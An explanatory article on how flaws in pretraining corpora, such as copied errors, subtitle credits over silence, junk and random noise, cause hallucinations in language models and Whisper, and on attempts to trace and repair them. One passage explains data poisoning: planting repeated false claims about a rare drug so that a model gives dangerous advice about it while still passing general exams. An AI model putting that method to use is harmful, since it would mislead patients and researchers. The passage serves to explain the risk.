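# How flaws in pretraining data lead to hallucinations and uneven quality, and how to trace them

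## What a pretraining corpus is and what can go wrong in it

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text or audio from which a model first learns, before its developers tune it for use. Language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn mostly from web pages, with some code, academic papers and encyclopedia articles. Speech recognition models learn from recordings and their transcripts. Hardly anyone wrote or recorded this material to train a model. Developers collect it in bulk, and it contains errors and filler text and covers some people and places far more than others.

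The finished models make odd mistakes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Speech recognition models also make such mistakes. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, gave OpenAI's Whisper 301,317 clips without speech, some of them silent. Whisper wrote text for 40.3% of the clips, and about one in ten of these invented transcripts read "thanks for watching". Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, tested the same version of Whisper on 800 clips of environmental sound and found a similar rate, 44.25%,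 even with Whisper's built-in check for missing speech switched on.

If the corpus caused both mistakes, it did so in different ways. A model can invent a wrong birthday that nobody ever published, but "Thanks for watching" is a phrase people do say at the end of online videos. How much of a model's bad behaviour comes from its training data, and how anyone could tell, depends on what is in that data and how it got there.

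### How developers build a corpus

Most companies keep their corpora private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its models with all their training data, so its OLMo series is the best place to look. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a recent model in the series, describes the whole process.

The raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. The team used 104 snapshots, running to the end of 2024. A program first extracted the text from the HTML, with the aim of keeping only what a person would read. The next step was filtering, which means removing documents by rules or by an automatic quality score. The rules removed pages from known spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated text, and pages that a language classifier did not recognise as English.

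Most of what remained was still copies. Deduplication, the removal of identical or nearly identical text, took three passes. One computed a fingerprint of every document and kept a single document per fingerprint. Another looked for near-copies, such as one article on two sites with different headers, and kept the most recently crawled version. The last removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from within documents, leaving at least one copy of each in the corpus.

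| Stage (*Olmo 3*) | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Crawled | 252.6 billion |
| After filtering rules | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Duplication on this scale is normal. Exact matching alone reduced the documents collected for *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus built from twelve years of Common Crawl, from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion.

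The drop from 9.7 to 3.15 billion comes from choices about quality and proportion. The Olmo 3 team trained a small classifier to score every page. Its examples of good text were chatbot conversations, instruction data and answers from a forum where people explain things simply, and its examples of bad text came from an ordinary web crawl. A page therefore scores well when it resembles a helpful explanation, whether or not the explanation is true. The team then sampled higher-scoring pages more heavily. One illustrative setting removes the bottom 40% of pages and includes each page in the top 5% seven times.

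Mixing determines how much of each topic and source goes into the corpus. The team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them, fitted a regression to predict test performance from the mixture, and chose the mixture with the best predicted result. That mixture had a much larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web as a whole. About one in eighty crawled documents remained at the end of the process.

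Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, counted 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the data used across all training stages of an earlier model, OLMo 2 32B. Reading one document per second, without sleep, would take a century. More than 95% of the pretraining text comes from the web, according to Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, and about 0.1% comes from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. Walsh and colleagues give 3.9 trillion tokens for pretraining data that Liu and colleagues put at nearly 4.6 trillion, because token counts depend on how a program splits words. The model went over the data about one and a half times. OLMo 2's training data is no longer especially large. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports training on 20.7 trillion tokens, after much the same sequence of extraction, rules, deduplication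 and scoring.

### How text becomes a model

Training on this text is a guessing exercise. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this with the token that really does come next, and adjusts the model's parameters so that the real one would have received more probability. The quantity it tries to make small, over the whole corpus, is

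$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. If the model gave the real next token a probability of one half, that position adds 0.69 to the total. If it gave one in a hundred, the position adds 4.6.

This formula has no term for truth, so training adjusts the parameters to predict wrong dates and cookie notices just as it does correct dates. Any preference for true statements has to come from the text itself, for example because many documents agree on the right answer while the wrong answers differ from one another.

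Pretraining produces a base model, the model before any later tuning. OLMo 2's developers finish the base model with a short "mid-training" stage on selected web pages and synthetic mathematics problems. Post-training then turns the base model into a product, through stages such as reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on example answers. It uses far less text than pretraining. For OLMo 2 32B it used 1.6 billion tokens, under 0.04% of the total, so most of the facts the model can state presumably come from earlier training.

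In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) similarly trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio, paired with whatever transcripts came with it. Whisper also predicts text token by token, using the audio and the words so far, so it learns what people tend to say as well as how speech sounds.

Nobody checked these transcripts one by one, but Radford and colleagues wrote filters to catch captions made by other speech recognition software, which often come in all capitals or without commas. They also dropped speech recognition pairs where the spoken and written languages differed. After training a first model, they ranked the data sources by error rate and size, inspected them by hand, and found many transcripts that were incomplete or out of step with the audio. Ranking and inspecting sources helps find bad ones, but it does much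 less to catch a bad transcript inside a good source.

### The faults

False statements are the most obvious flaw in a corpus, but they are hard to count because counting them requires knowing the truth. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, got around this by looking for statements that the responsible institution had corrected. In a training dataset of EU law, 1,989 of 2,082 testable errors still appeared in their original form. For example, the French text of one directive sets the minimum time for keeping certain records at one year, but the official correction changed this to two years. Gracia also estimates that peS2o, the collection behind OLMo 2's academic papers, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that nothing in the collection mentions the retraction for 79% of them.

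These numbers show only that the data contains errors, not that models trained on it learn them. Gracia compared a model trained on legal text, including the faulty dataset, with the model it started from, and found that the trained model was no more likely to favour the wrong wording (53.0% of pairs against 54.6%). *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) also points out that corpora often contain contradictory answers to the same question, and that models trained on them still tend to favour the correct one.

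Junk and boilerplate are text from which a model can learn little or nothing, such as menus, page footers, formatting debris, and legal notices repeated across many sites. Cleaning removes much of it. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that cleaning can never remove all of it, because cleaning a web-scale corpus exhaustively takes too much computing.

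The equivalent problem for speech is audio paired with the wrong text. The text may be good English and still be wrong because the recording doesn't contain it. Radford and colleagues found a mild case in early versions of Whisper, which tended to add speakers' names that were nearly always wrong. Many transcripts in the corpus included the speaker's name, which thirty seconds of audio rarely reveal, so the model learned to add a name without being able to work out the right one. A short round of extra training on transcripts without names fixed this.

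Rare coverage differs from other faults because there is nothing in the corpus to correct. The many facts, topics and groups that each appear rarely in the corpus are called the long tail. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, ranked 65,026 research concepts by their frequency in the scholarly literature and found that frequency falls off roughly as the rank to the power of −1.23. On that curve, the thousandth concept appears about one five-thousandth as often as the first. Scholarly literature is only a stand-in for a training corpus, but there is no reason to expect coverage on the web to be more even.

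Skewed coverage of groups is a flaw in which a corpus contains little data for particular people, such as the speakers of a language or the inhabitants of a country. Whisper's training data contains 680,000 hours of audio, of which 117,000 cover 96 languages other than English. That averages about 1,200 hours per language, compared with several hundred thousand for English. Olmo 3's web text is deliberately skewed by a filter that keeps only English.

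The last fault is material removed by filters. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OLMo 2's web text is the top 10% of an already deduplicated crawl, as ranked by a quality classifier. Guo and colleagues warn that automatic filters can mistake rare, useful documents for junk. The Olmo 3 team discarded academic PDFs that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, which removed many badly converted files and presumably some decent statistical reports. A filter meant to fix one fault can therefore worsen the coverage of rare material, and the corpus contains no trace of what was removed.

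### Hallucination and worse service

A hallucination is fluent output that is false or has no support in the input, such as an invented citation or a transcribed sentence that nobody spoke. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source the model is working from, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source doesn't contain. An extrinsic addition can be true.

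Many bad outputs are not hallucinations. If a speech model writes "this guy" for "the sky", Barański and colleagues would call that mishearing, because the sounds are close. A model that makes such errors twice as often for speakers with one accent as for speakers with another serves the first group worse without inventing anything. The same is true of a chatbot that says "I don't know" about small countries but answers questions about large ones.

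Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription accuracy, blurs this distinction. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. Over pure silence the divisor is zero, so the rate is undefined even if the transcript says "thanks for watching". When there is some speech, invented words are counted together with misheard ones. Barański and colleagues added other sounds before or after speech and got a word error rate of 104.8% from Whisper. A rate above 100% is only possible with added words. Cutting out the non-speech parts before transcription lowered the rate to 8.0%, so nearly all of the original error came from those parts. Someone who saw only the first number might have concluded that Whisper could not understand the speakers.

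### Where the explanations part

There are three main views on what causes these failures. The first is that models invent what the corpus rarely mentions. Smith and colleagues found that models recall scholarly references more accurately when the model is larger and the corpus covers the topic better. The second is that models learn the errors in the corpus, as Whisper did with speakers' names. The third, held by Kalai and colleagues, is that training and grading methods would cause errors even if every document were true.

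All three explanations can be partly right, but they imply conflicting fixes. For example, if the gaps between groups come from rarity, quality should fall roughly in line with the amount of a group's speech or writing in the corpus, and adding more should help, but if they come from bad transcripts, adding more data with equally bad transcripts won't help.

People who blame different causes for a model's errors also disagree about cleaning the corpus. Those who blame errors in the text naturally favor it, while those who blame the rarity of some facts worry that a filter will delete the few pages on a subject. If Kalai and colleagues are right, base models will still make some errors however clean the text is.

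An output may not be traceable to a single document in the training data. A copied error has a source document, at least in principle, but an invented birthday may have none, or thousands of documents containing other people's birthdays may each have influenced it slightly. Liu and colleagues built a tool that finds passages in OLMo's training data matching a model's output word for word, but they warn against treating a match as the cause.

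## The view that models learn the errors in the corpus

A model trained to predict a corpus also learns to predict the corpus's mistakes. This is the simplest explanation for bad outputs, and it is clearly right for some of them. But bad data can do harm in two ways, which people often confuse. It can lead a model to repeat an error from the corpus, or it can make the model worse even on subjects the bad data didn't cover. In principle, someone could find the source of a repeated error and delete it. The more general decline has no such source, and the only way to establish its cause is to compare the model with one trained on better data.

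Whisper is a good case for studying repeated errors, because the correct transcript of a silent recording is not in dispute. It is empty.

### How sign-offs get attached to silence

An online video might end with twenty seconds of music and no speech, but its subtitle file might have one more line, perhaps the subtitler's name or a thank-you to the viewers. Radford and colleagues cut Whisper's training audio into 30-second segments and paired each segment with the part of the transcript that fell within it. Such a video would give them a segment of music paired with that extra line.

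In training, Whisper receives the music and has to predict the credit. Its loss falls when it gives the credit a higher probability, just as it does for spoken words. One such example has little effect. But the music and background noise differ from video to video, while the credit is often the same string of words, so the model learns to associate that string with the absence of speech.

Whisper's training data also included correctly labelled silence. Radford and colleagues trained the model to output a special no-speech marker for segments without speech, but they used only a sample of those segments, which may have made hallucinations more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has 1,000 silent segments, of which 900 have no text and 100 have a sign-off. A model that predicts this mixture well gives sign-offs a probability of 10%. If the developers keep one in ten of the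 segments without text, 90 remain against 100 with sign-offs, and the probability rises to 53%. The example assumes that all the silent segments with text were kept, which seems likely if the developers used the transcripts to identify segments without speech.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the text, as a language model conditioned on audio. When the audio contains no evidence of words, as in a silent recording, the decoder relies on its language prior, which is its expectation of which words are likely before it considers the particular input. Each word then makes the next one easier to predict, so after "thanks for" the word "watching" is highly predictable.

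As a safeguard, Whisper discards a segment's text if the no-speech marker has a probability above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the written tokens is below −1 (about 37% per token). Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that invented text often comes with high confidence and a low no-speech probability, so it passes both tests. Stock phrases are particularly likely to pass.

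### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

Barański and colleagues assembled a large collection of invented transcripts, and much of it is repetitive. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala group the recurring phrases into acknowledgments, subtitle-style phrases, fillers, applause markers and imitations of animal noises. Zolkepli counts 30,407 distinct phrases in the full collection. Barański and colleagues reduced these to a list of 294 common ones, which users can delete from transcripts automatically.

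How often Whisper invents text depends heavily on the audio and on what counts as text. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran the large-v3 version on 8,732 short clips of city noise and got some output for 99.97% of them. The output was "so" for 55.2% of the clips, and only 8.5% of the invented outputs were longer than five tokens. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala used the same dataset but left Whisper's safeguard on, and found a rate of 76.08%.

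Zolkepli found that large-v3 produced words for 26 of 42 silent clips (61.9%), and produced some output for all 42 if a lone full stop counts. With so few clips, one clip changes the rate by 2.4 percentage points. The rates were higher in the larger, more reliable tests: 97.0% of 600 music clips, 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds, and nearly all of 4,421 real recordings in which a speech detector found no voice. In that last group, 53.6% of the outputs exactly matched a phrase from a list of known hallucinations.

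The mispaired sign-offs explain some of what Whisper writes over noise, but probably not "So", the most common single output in the test by Wang and colleagues. "So" is a common way to start talking, not a subtitle credit, and a model could pick it up from good transcripts.

The examples in other languages are more striking. Healy's *The Sound of Silence* collects several from a public bug report. Whisper transcribes silence as the Arabic for "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". In German, it produces a credit to the broadcaster ZDF for subtitles made for the online network funk in 2017, and some Romanian transcripts end with a reminder to like and subscribe. The GDELT Project tested Whisper on a 2011 Amharic television news broadcast in *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models Revolution On YouTube*. The broadcast never mentions social media, but Whisper consistently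 added the kind of appeal people make at the end of YouTube videos.

### Which links are shown and which are inferred

Whisper's training data is private, so nobody outside OpenAI can look up the segments that contained these phrases. The explanation in Healy's post comes from a commenter on the bug report, who reasoned that subtitlers put their notices at the end, where videos tend to have music, applause or silence. Aparin and colleagues give much the same explanation as background and do not test it.

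The evidence is still good. A credit that names a German broadcaster, a network and a year is far too specific for a model to produce by chance, so it was almost certainly in the corpus. It is easy to infer that the credit appeared over silent footage. It is a further inference that training on such pairs of silence and text causes the behaviour, and retraining Whisper without them would test this directly.

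Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, offer a weaker argument. They cite reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube video as training text for GPT-4, and say this is consistent with how much YouTube language appears in the text Whisper invents. But Whisper produced those transcripts, so they don't show what it was trained on.

Early versions of Whisper invented speaker names, but stopped after training on transcripts without names, so the link to the data is much firmer in this case.

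Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested the general mechanism in a controlled experiment. They trained small speech recognisers from scratch on 360 hours of audiobooks, adding 10,000 pairs in which the text had nothing to do with the audio to the correct training pairs. They varied which side of the added pairs, audio or text, repeated.

| Mismatched pairs added (Frieske and Shi) | Average word error rate | Typical new fault |
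|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | |
| Varied audio, repeated texts | 27.4% | Writes out the repeated texts |
| Varied audio, varied texts | 13.9% | Invents fluent text, mostly after noise |
| Repeated audio, varied texts | 12.2% | Little change |
| Ten pairs, repeated many times | 15.4% | Gets stuck repeating words |

The row with varied audio and repeated texts most resembles subtitle credits, and its results match what the subtitle explanation predicts. The model trained on this data made the most errors by a wide margin. Frieske and Shi searched the training data for the closest matches to each hallucination and found that most of this model's hallucinations were copies of the repeated texts.

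When both the audio and the text varied across the mismatched pairs, the model learned that the text need not match the audio, because there was no single wrong phrase to copy. Its word error rate was only moderately higher than normal, but one second of random noise at the start of a recording made it much more likely to write a fluent sentence unrelated to the speech. These sentences were not in the training data, apart from an occasional name or term. Pairing text with the wrong audio therefore made one model repeat an error and the other generally less reliable.

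The experiment shows that repeated text over unrelated audio is enough to cause copying. Doubling the number of mismatched pairs made the patterns clearer. The experiment doesn't reproduce Whisper's situation exactly, because it used audiobooks with a clear speaker and the mismatched audio was speech.

Subtitles can also differ from the audio in smaller ways. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) notes that broadcast subtitles condense what people say and change the tense. A model trained on them may learn to make the same changes, and a test that measures word-for-word accuracy will count these as errors even when the meaning is right.

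### Speakers who pause

Recordings of ordinary conversation also contain silence, some people's much more than others'. Koenecke and colleagues took interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it hard to find words. They split the interviews into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each.

To find invented text, the researchers ran every segment through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text tended to change between runs while the real words stayed the same. They therefore picked out segments where the two transcripts differed and were longer than what the person had said, then checked them by hand. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in May one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

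They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses any invention that came out the same both times. A stock phrase like "thanks for watching" seems especially likely to repeat.

| Segments with invented text (Koenecke and colleagues) | Aphasia | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Speakers matched on age, education and other traits | 1.8% | 1.1% |

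Pauses probably explain the gap. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% in the control group. In a regression on several traits, a larger share of silence and a higher word count both predicted invented text. Aphasia itself had a weaker association that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Accents are a separate problem, because the model does have speech to transcribe.

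About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained content the researchers classed as harmful. Violent, sexual or stereotyping content appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and language typical of video hosts, thank-yous or web links in 8%. The transcript of one segment about Cinderella dancing with the prince ended with "Thank you for watching!"

Only that last category looks like copied subtitles, and it is small. Most of the inventions look more like the recipe, where Whisper continued the subject the speaker had started. It would be hard to trace such a sentence to a faulty transcript. The behaviour is closer to that of Frieske and Shi's model with varied mismatches, and Radford and colleagues did find many misaligned transcripts in Whisper's data. But a decoder that is good at continuing text might do the same after training on clean transcripts.

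Some evidence points to the decoder. Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through speech recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies and found no comparable invented text. This comparison is a bit unfair to Whisper, because they had chosen segments on which Whisper failed. Wang and colleagues ran Conformer-CTC, a recogniser with a different design, on all of their city noise clips. It produced text for 13.52% of them, compared with 99.97% for Whisper. But the other recognisers were also trained on different data, so neither comparison can separate the effect of design from that of data.

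Whisper improved during 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December, Whisper still invented text for 12 of the 187 segments, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. In the spring it had done so in 312 of 374 runs on the same segments, so the drop is much too large to be due to chance.

### Repairing Whisper

Several groups have tried to fix the fault inside the model. Wang and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible, the small components that determine which earlier parts of the text the model draws on for its next word. Whisper large-v3 has 20 of them in each layer of its decoder. The researchers switched off one head number at a time, then combinations, and measured the rate of invented text.

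Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together cut the hallucination rate from 99.97% to 24.10%. This is the basis for the claim that 3 of 20 heads account for over three quarters of the hallucinations. But each number refers to a head in every layer, so with 32 layers the three numbers cover 96 heads. Their effects also don't simply add up. Switching off heads 1 and 11 together reduced the rate less than switching off head 1 alone, and switching off a fourth head along with the three gave a worse result than switching off the three alone.

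Wang and colleagues then switched the heads back on and retrained just those three on 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. The rate fell to 15.51%, and accuracy on audiobooks barely changed. When they retrained the whole decoder the same way, the model almost completely stopped inventing text, but got every word of real speech wrong.

The other two groups did not change the model's parameters. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared the decoder's internal activity on silent clips that triggered text with its activity on silent clips that didn't. They found the directions in which the two differed most and removed the activity along those directions while the model was running. Aparin and colleagues similarly damped the internal features that best predicted a hallucination, but in the encoder, the part that processes the sound.

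| Repair to large-v3 | Invented text on non-speech audio | Effect on real speech |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain three heads on noise (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 15.51% | Word error rate 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Retrain whole decoder on noise (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 0.01% | Word error rate 100% |
| Damp encoder features (Aparin and colleagues) | 86.88% → 27.33% | Small rise in word error rate |
| Edit decoder activity when silence seems likely (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 44.25% → 8.38% | Word error rate 3.96% → 5.32%; rejects 1.85% of speech clips |

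The groups used different audio and different counting rules, so the rates are comparable only within a row. These repairs give little evidence of where the fault came from. Finding the heads that produce a sign-off locates the fault in the model but doesn't identify its cause in the data, which could be anything that shaped those heads.

### Why silence alone is not enough

As the ruined decoder shows, a model trained on silence can get every silent clip right by never writing anything. Zolkepli argues that milder versions of this problem occur whenever developers train a model to output nothing without also training it on real speech that contains the same phrases.

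His first piece of evidence is a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training. It produced text for only 16.7% of the silent clips. But when somebody said one of the stock phrases, it recovered the phrase only 41.1% of the time, against 68.0% for the OpenAI model it was built on. In another test, using clips of a word or phrase spoken several times in a row, it produced no text for 58.0% of the clips. The Malay version also differed from the OpenAI model in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the added non-speech audio caused these results.

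Zolkepli therefore ran a controlled version. He merged four public lists of phrases that Whisper had hallucinated into a lexicon of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. The great majority had turned up only once, and many were fragments of garbled transcription. He kept 3,882 that had turned up at least twice, used speech synthesis programs to record them in various voices, and threw out recordings that a speech recogniser couldn't transcribe. This left 29,112 clips in 83 languages, of which he used 22,845 for training.

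He then fine-tuned large-v3 in 33 different ways, varying the learning rate and which parts of the model could change. He ran each version twice, once on non-speech audio with empty transcripts plus some ordinary speech, and once on the same material plus the spoken phrases. If the phrases had no effect, the two runs should have performed about equally.

When trained with the spoken phrases, the model transcribed words in fewer real voice-free recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs and recovered more of the spoken phrases in 32. The median improvements were 12 and 19 percentage points, respectively. Without the spoken phrases, every run was worse at recovering them than the original Whisper. The best run recovered 60.2%, compared with 69.8% for Whisper.

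The model Zolkepli judges best wrote words over silence 2.4% of the time, down from 61.9%, and over real voice-free recordings 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9%, while its recovery of spoken phrases rose to 82.7%. It is an odd choice, because its word error rate on English audiobooks is 4.1% and Zolkepli treats 4.0% as the limit for a usable model. It also comes from one of the two pairs in which the twin without spoken phrases wrote words over non-speech less often, although that twin recovered only 51.1% of the phrases. Among the models within the limit, the best result on voice-free recordings was 61.1%, which is a real improvement on 99.9% but still means words written over most recordings in which nobody speaks.

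The reason the phrases helped is also somewhat uncertain. Adding them lowered the share of training clips with empty transcripts from 77% to 47%. Zolkepli regards this as part of how the method works, and it may be, but the model might have needed just more speech rather than those particular phrases. A third run with 22,845 clips of unrelated speech would have tested this. The test of spoken phrases also used synthetic voices like those in training, which probably made the models trained on them look better than they are.

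All the fine-tuned models got worse at other languages. On a test of 58 languages, the average character error rate (like word error rate, but counted in characters) rose from 0.305 for the original model to 0.398 for the headline model. Accuracy on English audiobooks barely changed in most runs, so a team that tested only in English would have missed the decline.

### Models trained on Whisper's transcripts

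Developers often use Whisper to make training data for other speech recognisers. They run it over recordings that have no transcripts, then train a new model, the student, on the transcripts it produces. Distil-Whisper and the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper were made this way. Nvidia's Granary dataset, which covers 25 European languages, also relies on automatic transcripts, and Nvidia trained its Canary and Parakeet models on it.

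If a teacher model transcribes music as "thanks for watching", that error could enter the new corpus as a correct transcript. Developers of student models guard against this, much as Whisper's developers filtered out machine-made captions. Distil-Whisper's developers kept only transcripts that passed an error check, and Granary's pipeline has a step for removing hallucinations.

Zolkepli thinks filtering cleans the corpus but leaves the behaviour in place. When a filter deletes a clip of music because Whisper wrote a sign-off over it, the student never learns to give an empty transcript for music. Cutting recordings down to the speech has the same effect. In a search for clips on which Whisper hallucinates, AudioSet, which contains uncut YouTube sound, yielded 54.70%, while GigaSpeech, which contains podcasts and YouTube videos cut to the speech, yielded 0.41%. A student trained on material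 like GigaSpeech would get almost no examples of silence.

This argument is reasonable, but Zolkepli didn't test any of the students, so the inheritance is a prediction, and it may not hold for all of them. A student that starts from a copy of Whisper's parameters could keep the sign-offs even if its own training data contained none. One trained from scratch on well-filtered transcripts would have no examples of sign-offs over music. It might output something else in silence, perhaps something just as wrong, but because of a gap in its training. Nvidia's developers added non-speech audio to Canary's training for this reason. Wang and colleagues cite published findings that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

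### False statements in text

Text has no equivalent of silent audio, for which any output is wrong, so it is harder to tell whether a language model has repeated an error or made one up. In the speech experiments, Frieske and Shi's model copied wrong text when the same text kept recurring. This suggests that a language model should learn a false statement when many documents make it in similar words and few contradict it, but learn little from scattered mistakes that each occur once. This may partly explain why the uncorrected errors that Gracia found in a dataset of EU law had no measurable effect on a model trained on it.

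Someone who wants a model to repeat a falsehood can deliberately plant it repeatedly in the training data. This is called data poisoning, and medicine is an obvious target. According to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, language models are very vulnerable to poisoning because they learn mainly from public web pages and crowdsourced material. Clinical researchers also tend to build on models that others have trained, so one poisoned model could affect many projects.

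The share of a corpus that an attacker controls can be a poor measure of the danger. If a trillion-token corpus contains 100,000 tokens about a rare drug, an attacker who adds a million tokens of false claims about the drug changes only about one millionth of the corpus, but false text on that subject then outweighs the rest by ten to one. The same number of false tokens about aspirin might have very little effect, because the corpus would also contain a great deal of accurate text about it. For the same reason, honest mistakes probably do the most harm on subjects that few people write about.

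A model poisoned in this way repeats an error but may be no weaker overall. It could do as well as before on general medical exams and still give dangerous advice about one drug. A quality team would have to ask about that drug to find the error.

### Junk posts

Junk text is a separate problem because it can make a model worse even when its content is harmless. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) tests the hypothesis that further pretraining on junk web text causes a lasting decline in a model's abilities. The experimenters assembled sets of junk and control posts from Twitter/X, trained existing language models on them, and then tested four kinds of cognitive ability. They report a decline that persisted after they tried several ways of reversing it.

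Using control posts from the same site was a good decision, because any difference between the effects of junk posts and encyclopedia articles might have come from the short, informal style of social media in general. If the result holds up, it is a case of junk data weakening the models' reasoning, since nobody claims that they failed the reasoning tests by repeating what the posts said.

The implications for a normal corpus are less clear, because the experiment added concentrated junk after the model's main training, whereas ordinary pretraining mixes junk with better text. A model just trained on many tweets may also have started to write like them, with shorter answers and fewer intermediate steps, which could lower its scores even if it had lost no knowledge. The decline persisted, which counts against this explanation, though perhaps not decisively.

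People also worry that junk uses up capacity. A model has a fixed number of parameters, and the ones it uses to predict navigation menus and cookie notices are not available for facts. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because a corpus with more junk usually has less of everything else.

### Random noise

Pure noise is the extreme case of junk, with nothing in it to learn. Web pages contain some, such as the long strings of letters and digits that programmers use to identify files. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested whether noise can make training diverge, meaning that the loss climbs and doesn't come back down. They added random tokens to clean text and trained language models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on the mixture.

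Chance plays a large part in whether a run diverges. Of four runs of the same model on the same mixture with 15% noise, two diverged. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated each setting 20 times with different random starting points and counted the runs that diverged, meaning that the loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. On clean text, none of the 20 runs diverged at any model size.

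Many runs diverged when trained with noise. For a model with 540 million parameters, no run diverged at 30% noise, and every run did at 70%. Larger models were more sensitive, mainly because they had more layers. A model with 35 layers diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise.

Random noise tokens drawn from a set of five did far more harm than tokens drawn from the full vocabulary of 200,000, no matter which five were used. This explains why Ru and colleagues, who drew their noise from the full vocabulary, had earlier found that noise does little harm. Inserting noise between the real tokens was worse than replacing real tokens with it.

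Random tokens harm how a model handles other text without teaching it an error to repeat, since it can't learn to predict them beyond learning which ones occur. Even in runs that didn't fail, more noise meant a higher loss on the clean tokens. The noise could have wasted capacity, but a simpler explanation is that the model saw less real text. Each run had about 5.2 billion tokens in total, so at 55% noise only about 2.3 billion were real text. A fair test of capacity would keep the amount of real text fixed and add the noise on top.

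Developers can check whether noise caused a divergence by looking at the model's attention scores, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others. In the runs on noisy text, divergence began to occur in settings where the largest score passed about 1,800. When too high a learning rate was the cause, the threshold was about 4,000. Cleaning the data was the best remedy. Where that was impossible, QK-layernorm, a standard technique for keeping these scores small, prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise.

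Noise on that scale would be easy to notice in a corpus that had gone through normal filtering. A diverged run is also easy to notice, because the loss climbs, and developers then start again, so the public never uses the resulting model. If noise contributes to the mistakes of finished chatbots, it must do so by damaging models in runs that didn't diverge. That damage is harder to detect, because the loss curve of a single run doesn't show how much better the model would have been on clean text.

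## The view that training and grading cause errors even with clean text

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model would still invent facts if developers removed every false statement and mismatched caption from its training corpus. They say pretraining leads a base model to write some falsehoods because it has to predict facts that cannot be worked out from the training data, and standard tests then reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The claim about pretraining is a theorem, while the claim about tests is an argument about incentives with thinner evidence behind it.

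Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can avoid writing false statements only by fitting the corpus badly in a particular way. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never writes anything false, and neither does one that only recites documents from a clean corpus.

### From writing statements to judging them

The proof compares writing with judging. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the corpus and half are plausible errors picked at random. The task is to tell which are which. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are $|E|$ possible errors, a statement counts as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and as an "error" otherwise. The theorem is

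$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the probability that a statement the model writes is false, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

One way a model can misjudge an item is to accept a false statement, which means it writes that statement with probability above $1/|E|$. The same statement makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the judging errors.

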